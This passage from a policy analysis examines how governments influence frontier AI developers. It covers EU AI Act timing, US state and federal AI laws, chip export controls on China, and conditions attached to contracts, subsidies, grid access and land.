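The early reports to the Commission about the July incidents may be another effect, since developers had by then been required to report serious incidents for almost a year. But both companies also disclosed the incidents publicly, so they might have told the Commission anyway.

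Developers have been much slower to describe their training data. A year after they were first required to publish a summary of it, the AI Office was still writing to companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined its informal talks. Many of these companies are probably far smaller than the frontier developers. Still, publishing a summary can expose a company to lawsuits from copyright owners, whereas most large developers had already written a safety framework.

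### The delay and the pressure from Washington

The EU amended the Act before most of its rules had taken effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers. Most of these rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. The rules for AI in products such as medical devices and toys will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

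According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amending law gives two reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and member states were slow to set up the authorities that enforce the rules.

The US government had also been pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. In November, Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. Vergnolle reports that American pressure on the Commission to scale back its enforcement against online platforms was still intense in December 2026.

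This pressure is difficult to separate from European demands for the same thing. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November, five days before Lutnick made his offer in Brussels, so the offer can't explain the proposal, although the earlier threats might.

The EU's choice of which rules to postpone is more informative than the timing of the delay. The Omnibus did not change the dates for the general-purpose model rules, which affect American frontier developers most directly. If Washington had largely dictated the delay, those rules should have been among the first postponed. The EU also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide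 turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

American pressure was therefore probably a minor cause of the postponement. It could have more influence over enforcement, where the Commission can give way without changing a law. So far it is hard for outsiders to tell whether this is happening. Virkkunen says the first actions are always requests for information, and a Commission afraid of tariffs would send the same letters as one carefully building a case.

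### American states

Unlike the EU, California is home to several of the developers it regulates, so it can use the powers of a home government as well as those of a large market. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model they release. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The law protects employees who report such dangers.

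New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban, cut the fines and bring the text close to that of California's law.

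The table compares the maximum penalties for the earlier example of a developer with a turnover of $60 billion. The last row covers a bill that two members of Congress circulated in June 2026, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

| Law | Maximum penalty | For the developer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | $1.8 billion |
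| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million to $3 million |
| Federal draft of June 2026 | $1 million per violation per day | Up to $365 million for a violation that lasts a year |

A $1 million fine would never persuade this developer to delay a model by six weeks. The state laws can work with small fines because they require little that the leading developers were not already doing. Anthropic, for example, said that SB 53 formalised practices it already followed. In December 2025 it published a separate compliance document for the law and kept its own safety policy voluntary. SB 53 may therefore do more to stop developers from abandoning these practices than to change them.

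Illinois went further with SB 315, which, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie, will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. He adds that Connecticut chose a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks. Frontier developers will find it harder to satisfy an audit with a document they already have, so Illinois may be the first state to change what they do.

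Another California bill, SB 813, offered an incentive instead of a penalty. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary, and its value to a developer would have depended on how much the developer feared being sued.

#### Colorado's retreat

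Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, which required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care that systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. The state postponed the law to June 2026. xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the new version relies on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

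Colorado's retreat from its law is unsurprising because the state is a medium-sized market with no frontier developer, and the law would have required more new work from companies than SB 53 did. The lawsuits were not the only reason for the retreat, since local businesses had opposed the law from the start.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones.

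The task force began work in January 2026, but other parts of the order had stalled by May, according to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In March the White House asked Congress for a national standard. It said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026), but accepted that they could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children. In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with federal rules. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to override state law.

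The most serious attempt to limit state regulation of developers is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she may advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Under this version, courts or an agency would have to decide which state laws are more protective. For instance, a state law with a shorter reporting deadline but no audit requirement might be stricter than the federal law in one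 respect and weaker in another.

Industry wants one set of AI rules nationwide. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued at a debate in December that conflicting state laws are especially expensive for small companies (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). This is a reasonable objection to a law like Colorado's but a weak one to SB 53, most of whose duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. CCIA also estimates that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through taxes on the extra growth it expects from faster AI adoption (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

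Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposes a three-year freeze on state laws because he thinks AI changes too quickly. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle issues such as deepfakes and children's safety. But his own bill resembles SB 53, which suggests some states are regulating frontier developers mainly because Congress has not.

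A federal law can be at least as strict as the state laws it replaces. The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, but it would have required independent audits every six months, twice as often as Illinois does. The danger for supporters of strict rules is that the audit requirement and the freeze would both have expired after three years, leaving states to start again.

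### Is there a Brussels effect?

The Brussels effect on frontier models has so far been weak and mostly limited to documents. The strongest evidence for it is that most leading American developers signed the Code, and two of them revised or completed worldwide safety frameworks soon afterwards. Duties to produce such documents had seemed the most likely to spread.

The evidence against a larger effect is stronger. The main frameworks predate the EU's duties, and the known launch delays were local. No frontier developer is known to have moved its training or postponed a release worldwide to satisfy the EU. This matches the earlier prediction for a large, rich market with few developers of its own.

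A company under pressure from governments can make some changes worldwide and limit others to certain countries. After several governments objected in January 2026 to sexualised images made with Grok, X said it would stop Grok's account, for all users, from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. But it blocked users from generating new images of that kind only in countries where they are illegal.

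The EU's ideas may have influenced foreign laws, since California's SB 53 and the EU's Code both require safety frameworks and incident reports. But California could have taken these ideas from developers, who had already adopted them voluntarily. CERRE considers the laws in California and New York broadly consistent with the Biden administration's approach. As more governments require the same documents, it will also become harder to tell which government a developer is obeying.

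The Commission does not seem to expect access to its market to be enough to move developers. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American midterm elections, and that Virkkunen is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. But the Commission has not yet used its strongest powers. If it ordered a developer to withdraw a model until outside experts had tested it, the developer would have to fix the model for everyone, sell Europeans a different version, or sell them nothing.

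## Do controls on chips change what foreign developers do?

The EU can stop foreign developers from selling in its market. The United States can also block their access to supplies they need, and since October 2022 it has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

### How American law reaches chips made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency behind the June order against Anthropic, decides which chips need an export licence. It measures them by total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it almost always refused them.

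TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so an ordinary export law would not cover a shipment from there to China. The foreign direct product rule does, because it puts a foreign-made good under American law if the maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as every leading chip factory does. The chip stays under American law even after someone abroad builds it into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Since November 2026 a factory has also needed a licence to hand over a data-centre chip, whatever its destination, unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that this will disrupt designers even in friendly countries such as Israel.

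US controls still depend on allies. China has no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines because the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one there. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also began requiring export licenses for less advanced equipment. That October, BIS extended its equipment controls to more tools and 21 more countries, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. If the United States had acted alone, Chinese factories could have replaced many American tools with Japanese ones.

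Taiwan's role is to catch chip orders that hide the real buyer. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei processor. South Korea matters because it is home to the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix. Both also run factories in China, and they now need a new American licence each year to send chipmaking tools there, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a vendor's blog post. This requirement gives the US government some leverage over both companies.

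### What the H200 rule allowed, and what arrived

In December 2025, after a meeting with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS now judges applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that:

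- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from one;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the buyer is not a military user and will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test each shipment, if only by sampling.

The chips must pass from Taiwan through the United States for the laboratory test, and they incur a 25 percent tariff there. Trump linked the tariff to his earlier promise to allow the sales in return for a quarter of the revenue, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese-owned companies in third countries still face the presumption of denial.

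Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Beijing then withheld import approval for most of the chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, put the number waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips waiting there had presumably already cleared Washington's controls.

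Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, and on 17 November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the $2.4 billion covers the whole Hopper family of chips, to which the H200 belongs. The sum also looks too small for the reported stockpile of 600,000 H200s, which would be worth about $11 billion even at half the unofficial late-2025 price of around $37,000 each. Nvidia may have sold many in earlier quarters, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

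### Smuggled chips and rented chips

A Chinese developer that cannot get a licence has other options, including buying smuggled chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, including H200s. Since 2024, investigators have also been looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into the diversion of chips to China (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026)). The total amount of smuggling can't be estimated from prosecutions, because they cover only the smugglers who were caught.

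Prices provide a little more evidence of scarcity. One of CNA's sources said that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation that Washington does not allow China to buy, cost more than 20 million yuan. Only one person reported these asking prices, which reflect Beijing's import limits and growing demand as well as American controls.

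Some Chinese companies may have bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. BIS has required a licence for sales to any Chinese-owned company, wherever it is located, since November 2023. But in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the end of the Biden administration. Some sellers seem to have thought that the older requirement had lapsed too. Quartz (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Chinese firms had acquired Blackwell chips this way in countries such as Malaysia. BIS restated the requirement on 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig (2026). It also let "bona fide" data centres keep using the chips they had, but did not define "bona fide", according to Holland & Knight (2026).

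Renting was simpler because the chips never had to enter China or belong to a Chinese firm. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. BIS had once advised that selling computing power was not an export.

That changed on 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H200s, far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient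 is American-owned.

BIS may not have the authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the agency lobbied for a bill that would have given it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it lacked that power. The bill never became law. BIS now also says that many of the past rentals were illegal, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

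### Three aims that pull against each other

Officials defend chip controls as a way to slow a rival, as a bargaining tool, and occasionally as a way to make AI safer. A control can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others.

| Aim | What success would look like | What selling H200s does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow a rival | Chinese models trail further than they would have without controls | Works against it |
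| Gain something to trade | Beijing gives something up in return for looser controls | Helps, if Beijing wants the chips |
| Change a developer's conduct | A Chinese developer tests, secures or holds back a model to get chips | Could help, but the licence conditions ask for nothing of the kind |

#### Slowing a rival

Chinese models are close behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones. It measures how long open-weight models take to match a closed model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found two Chinese models four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks.

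The gap between American and Chinese developers doesn't show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how large it would have been if Chinese developers had been able to buy all the chips they wanted. They might have caught up or pulled ahead.

Both measurements also leave out much of what developers use chips for. A benchmark score describes one model, and a developer can reach a good score with a single well-planned training run. Developers need many more chips to test ideas, serve hundreds of millions of users or run thousands of agents at once. Those who are behind can need less computing power if they read published research or train on a better model's answers, which narrows the gap regardless of chip supply. Epoch's figure is even less reliable as a guide to China, because some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed. Neither measurement includes unreleased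 models that developers use internally.

Finally, the gap reflects the controls as BIS enforced them. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest the models were trained on Blackwell chips. If the method is sound, some of the best Chinese models owe their quality partly to hardware that their developers could not legally import. The patterns would not show whether the developers smuggled or rented the chips. Supporters of the controls can fairly blame weak enforcement for this, though that defense is less convincing after four years.

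The November rule is a better test than anything so far because it closes a large and fairly well-understood source of computing on a known date. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China". If he is right, and BIS refuses most of the licences, Chinese developers should release fewer large models or fall further behind in the second half of 2027. If neither happens, rented computing mattered less than US officials thought, or the developers found another way to get computing.

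Even a four-month lead over Chinese competitors may also make it easier for American developers to accept Washington's voluntary review, since the review takes at most 30 days.

#### Gaining something to trade

The evidence is clearest for the second aim. On 29 September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. Ten days later, Beijing announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, whose supply China dominates. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each side suspended its measure, which Squire Patton Boggs (2025) describes as an exchange. The United States suspended its rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

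The main thing Washington got for its rule was the removal of a threat that the rule may have provoked. It has since had trouble using H200 sales as a concession, because permission to buy the chips gives it little leverage when Beijing does not want Chinese companies to buy them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve sales faster while Beijing was keeping the chips out.

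The United States and China are still bargaining over chips. Trump suggested in November that Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Beijing threatened countermeasures over the rule on rented chips, and its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of the month (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

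A control that one president can trade away also does less to slow foreign developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, favoured selling chips to China, so a Chinese developer planning next year's training has to guess which part of the administration will win.

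#### Changing how a developer behaves

Chip controls have changed Chinese developers' behavior a good deal, though rarely in ways the US government wanted. The developers moved computing to Southeast Asia and learned to do more with weaker hardware. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the rules, and its engineers redesigned the training to work around the chip's slower connections. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that they can import legally, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

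No Chinese developer is known to have tested a model for dangerous capabilities, protected its weights or delayed a release in order to get chips, and Washington has not asked for this. The closest requirements are in the H200 conditions, which make the buyer screen remote users and describe its physical security, but these protect the chips and do not cover the models the buyer trains. BIS could add a condition on models, for example by approving chips only for developers that publish safety tests. It would then have to check the tests, and Beijing might forbid its companies to take part.

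The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to the third aim, mainly for American developers. It would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, and given foreign data centres that met security standards easier access to chips. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

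The most common objection is that the controls create a protected market for China's chipmakers. Huawei might win the orders that Nvidia has to refuse, and it can use the money and experience to build a better chip. Programmers who have learned to write for Huawei's chips also have less reason to return to Nvidia's. Trump made a version of this argument in November, saying that if America does not sell chips, China will "make them themselves" (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a related reason for the H200 rule in January, saying that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

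The events of 2026 weaken this objection. Washington allowed H200 sales to China, but Beijing blocked most of them to protect domestic suppliers. Beijing had been subsidising chipmakers since long before 2022, and it seems to want American chips only where its own fall short. The Information reported in July that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but wanted them to run the finished models on Chinese chips. Selling more H200s on those terms would help Chinese companies with training, which Chinese chips do worst, without competing in Huawei's main market, chips for running finished models.

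Chinese chipmakers do not appear to lack demand, either. Their main limit is still their factories' equipment. If Huawei could make enough good chips, buyers would not be paying three times last year's price for an H200. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, a third of the number of H200s now reported to be in Hong Kong. That is an American official's estimate, and output has probably grown since, given the reported Chinese-built cluster of 100,000 chips.

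The objection is stronger over a longer period. A decade of guaranteed sales could fund the development of Chinese lithography machines, and then the equipment controls would lose their effect as well. No one knows how soon that might happen. A policy that keeps changing probably helps Huawei most, because Chinese buyers conclude that American supply is unreliable but still get American chips.

### Could the allies use their chokepoints on American developers?

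China's rare-earth controls showed that a government that controls a supply chokepoint can get the US government to change its position within weeks. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan hold chokepoints that matter even more to AI. They could in principle demand something of OpenAI or Google, such as outside testing, but none of them has tried.

Dutch and Taiwanese chip suppliers are several steps removed from AI developers, which makes it hard for their governments to target particular developers. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports of chipmaking machines, it would affect every developer in the world, along with carmakers and phone companies, and only after a year or more, because the machines already in use would keep running. Taiwan could be more selective by, for instance, telling TSMC to refuse to make Google's own chips, but most developers use Nvidia's, and TSMC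 cannot choose who gets those.

The United States could also retaliate. ASML's machines contain American parts, including the light source, which an ASML subsidiary builds in San Diego. Samsung and SK Hynix need American licences for their Chinese factories. Above all, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection, and the Netherlands relies on NATO. China could confront the United States because it doesn't depend on it in any of these ways.

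There is one well-known case of an American ally using a chokepoint against another. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. South Korean manufacturers kept producing, found other suppliers and increased domestic production of the chemicals. By the time Japan dropped the restrictions in 2023, its chemical companies had lost some of the business.

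## What can governments ask for in return for contracts, money, power and land?

A government that would hurt itself by cutting off a developer can instead use conditionality, attaching duties to something it offers, such as a contract, grant, building permit or grid connection. This often needs no new law, because the developer agrees to the duties in return for what it gets.

### When conditions work

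A developer will accept an offer with a duty attached if the offer's value, minus the cost of the duty, is greater than the value of the best rival offer. If one state offers a site worth $5 billion to the developer and a neighbour offers one worth $4.8 billion with no duties, the first state can't ask for anything that costs the developer more than $200 million, however badly the developer needs electricity.

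The government must also be able to check whether the developer is meeting its duty. A meter shows how much power a data centre uses, and an inspector can count jobs, but only specialists can judge whether a developer tested a model properly. The government must then be able to withdraw or recover the benefit if the developer falls short. It can stop a yearly tax break, but it may have to sue to recover a grant.

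Governments gain bargaining power once the developer has built something. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern, mainly in mining and oil, as the obsolescing bargain. A host government attracts a foreign firm with generous terms, then rewrites them after the firm has invested money it can't easily recover.

A data centre is less tied to its location than a mine. The building and grid connection stay, but most of the money goes into chips, which the owner can ship elsewhere if export rules allow. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* notes that the chips cost vastly more than the electricity to run them, so an owner loses far more from an idle site than it saves on power bills. A host government's threat to cut the power is therefore strongest soon after the chips arrive, weakens as they age, and strengthens again when the owner wants to install new ones.

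The threat also first affects the owner, which is often a cloud company rather than the developer training models there. To influence the developer, a government needs the duty written into the lease as well.

### Public contracts

An agency can easily stop buying a model, but the contract may be worth little to the developer. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to US federal agencies for $1 for a year. Presumably they wanted the prestige and later sales, which a government can bargain over, but the threat of losing the $1 payment would not persuade a developer to delay a profitable model.

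American purchasing rules affect developers' conduct. Under guidance from April 2025, contracts must bar suppliers from training their commercial models on an agency's non-public data without consent. Cloud services generally need a federal security authorisation before agencies can use them. In July 2025 Trump's Executive Order 14319 added that the language models agencies buy must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A supplier whose model does not meet these requirements may have to pay for its removal. Suppliers can show compliance by disclosing, for example, the standing instructions they give the model.

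None of these terms requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the military used the contract to seek fewer restrictions on the model.

Government buyers could ask for more without burdening developers much. The leading firms already test their models, so an agency could demand the full results before it signs a contract. As with rules on market access, other users would benefit only if the requirement covered the underlying model and not just a filter.

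### Subsidies and shares in chipmakers

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States. Recipients had to agree not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. Those that asked for more than $150 million also had to plan childcare for their workers and share part of any unexpectedly high profits. The government paid in instalments as factories reached agreed milestones, so it could withhold later payments.

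The US government gave up some of its leverage over Intel in August 2025, when it took about 10 percent of the company's shares in exchange for $8.9 billion in awards it had not yet paid. Intel said the deal cancelled the government's rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion and to share in the resulting profits. The government took no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. A state that owns shares in a company loses money when it restricts that company, which may make it more reluctant to regulate.

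The EU's first Chips Act, from 2023, concentrated on supply, and the European Commission's proposed Chips Act 2.0 would also try to create demand for European chips. *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Brussels could prioritise certain chip orders in a crisis, even where this overrides existing contracts. Permits are another target, because approving an advanced chip factory takes an average of 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing places, according to Computer Weekly's *EU unveils full-stack sovereignty package to build Euro tech muscle*.

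The main conditions in these programmes concern factories, jobs, profits and China, as might be expected when the recipients make chips and do not train frontier models. To influence a developer through these programmes, a government would have to require the chipmaker to pass a duty on to its customers.

### Permits and electricity

Time is probably the most valuable thing a government can offer a data centre. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States worth roughly $10 billion over its life.

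| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

These conclusions are tentative because much of the relevant data is private. But if the loss from delay grows in proportion to a site's size, saving a year on a one-gigawatt site is worth more than $5 billion. In the earlier example, a six-week worldwide delay for testing cost a developer about $1.15 billion. A government that could save a developer a year, and had no rival offering the same, could ask for a lot in return.

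Speed has a serious weakness as a bargaining chip because a government can't take back the time a developer has gained once its data centre is running. To keep its leverage, the government would have to attach the duty to something that continues, such as the electricity supply or an operating permit.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest fast-track reviews for projects that use clean energy, pay for grid improvements or make tax commitments. Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity* (2026) advises regions to ask for investment in local innovation and talent. Local governments have good reasons to want these things, but none of them would change how a developer tests or secures a model.

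#### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the main Texas grid, and stopped new connections until it was finished. Companies had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centres. The total was more than five times the highest demand the grid had ever met, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

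Abbott said the audit was necessary because some data centres had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use. He now requires each project to disclose its owners, finances, public subsidies, expected power and water use, and plans to limit noise and traffic before it can be connected. None of the demands listed in Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) concerns which models a developer will train at the site or how it will protect them.

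Texas also has some control over data centres that are already running. Under a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, the grid operator can order large users to switch to backup generators in an emergency. If that is not enough, utilities must cut off new large users that are not critical. The law allows the state to withdraw electricity in this way only to protect the grid.

Developers may be able to avoid Texas's pause on data center grid connections. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that it may not cover sites that generate all their own power, or the roughly 50 counties outside the main grid. Gas turbines are the obvious way to generate power on site, but buying them uses up some of the time and money a developer hoped to save. In July, New York had already imposed a one-year halt on similar projects, according to International Business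 Times' *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. When several states pause at once, every developer has worse alternatives, so each state can ask for more.

#### Federal land

In 2025 Anthropic asked the US government for faster permits and the option to build on federal land. The government has since offered both. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) reports that, in return, large technology companies have promised to pay for grid upgrades and build power sources for their new data centres. This bargain protects other electricity customers from higher bills.

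President Biden had come closer to trading land for safety commitments. His Executive Order 14141 of January 2025 offered federal sites for gigawatt-scale clusters. The official who led the work says in ChinaTalk's *Energy* that training frontier models takes clusters of that size. Companies that leased a site would have had to meet security standards and help the federal body that tests AI models, then called the AI Safety Institute, evaluate models for national security risks. Trump revoked the order six months later, apparently before any developer had signed a lease under it.

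Nobody knows whether developers would have accepted these terms. They could build on private land in Texas without the extra duties, so the federal sites would have had to be much cheaper or faster to build on. But the order shows that a government can write a testing duty into a lease.

### Agreements to host data centres

In the Gulf, the host government made most of the promises. When Washington agreed in May 2025 to let the United Arab Emirates buy large numbers of advanced chips, the UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large as its own and to tighten its rules against diverting American technology. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that the UAE could not ask for much more because getting permission for the chips was already contentious. The UAE's security promises covered its own handling of the technology and did not require any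 testing by OpenAI, which planned to use the first large site.

European hosts have struggled to get the investment at all. OpenAI has partly withdrawn from its Stargate Norway project, which Leicht says is now mainly Microsoft's. It also pulled back from its British data-centre plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices. A wider technology agreement between Britain and the United States stalled after American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks.

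Britain did discuss safety with OpenAI. In a July 2025 memorandum, the two sides agreed to explore investment in data centres and to share more technical information with the UK AI Security Institute. But the memorandum is not legally binding, and Britain did not make any particular benefit conditional on sharing the information.

In South Korea, OpenAI and the science ministry agreed in October 2025 to study sites outside the Seoul region, which would spread jobs and growth. American local governments also tend to measure success by investment. One OpenAI project must spend at least $20 billion to qualify for local building incentives, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI fight for compute*. Governments rarely publish these agreements in full, so some may contain undisclosed security or testing requirements.

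### Trading computing capacity for access to models

In *Cut Off*, Leicht argues that middle powers should instead ask for guaranteed access to frontier models. He expects access to the best models to become scarce, because developers lack computing capacity, worry about misuse and theft, and face growing pressure from Washington. A country could offer a data centre cheap or guaranteed electricity in return for a contract in which the centre's owner or the developer commits to always supplying the country with frontier models. If the firm broke the contract, the country would cut the power, leaving the firm with an expensive data centre it couldn't run.

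He proposes parity with the American commercial market. If Anthropic sells a model to the American public, it would also have to sell that model in every country that hosts one of its data centres under such a contract. He told 80,000 Hours that a country able to deliver about a gigawatt within one to two years could probably get these terms. He would rather countries signed with developers than with the US government, which might reopen a deal over an unrelated dispute. Developers with data centres abroad would then have their own reasons to lobby Washington against export limits. Chatham House similarly recommends trading specialised national capabilities for guaranteed long-term access.

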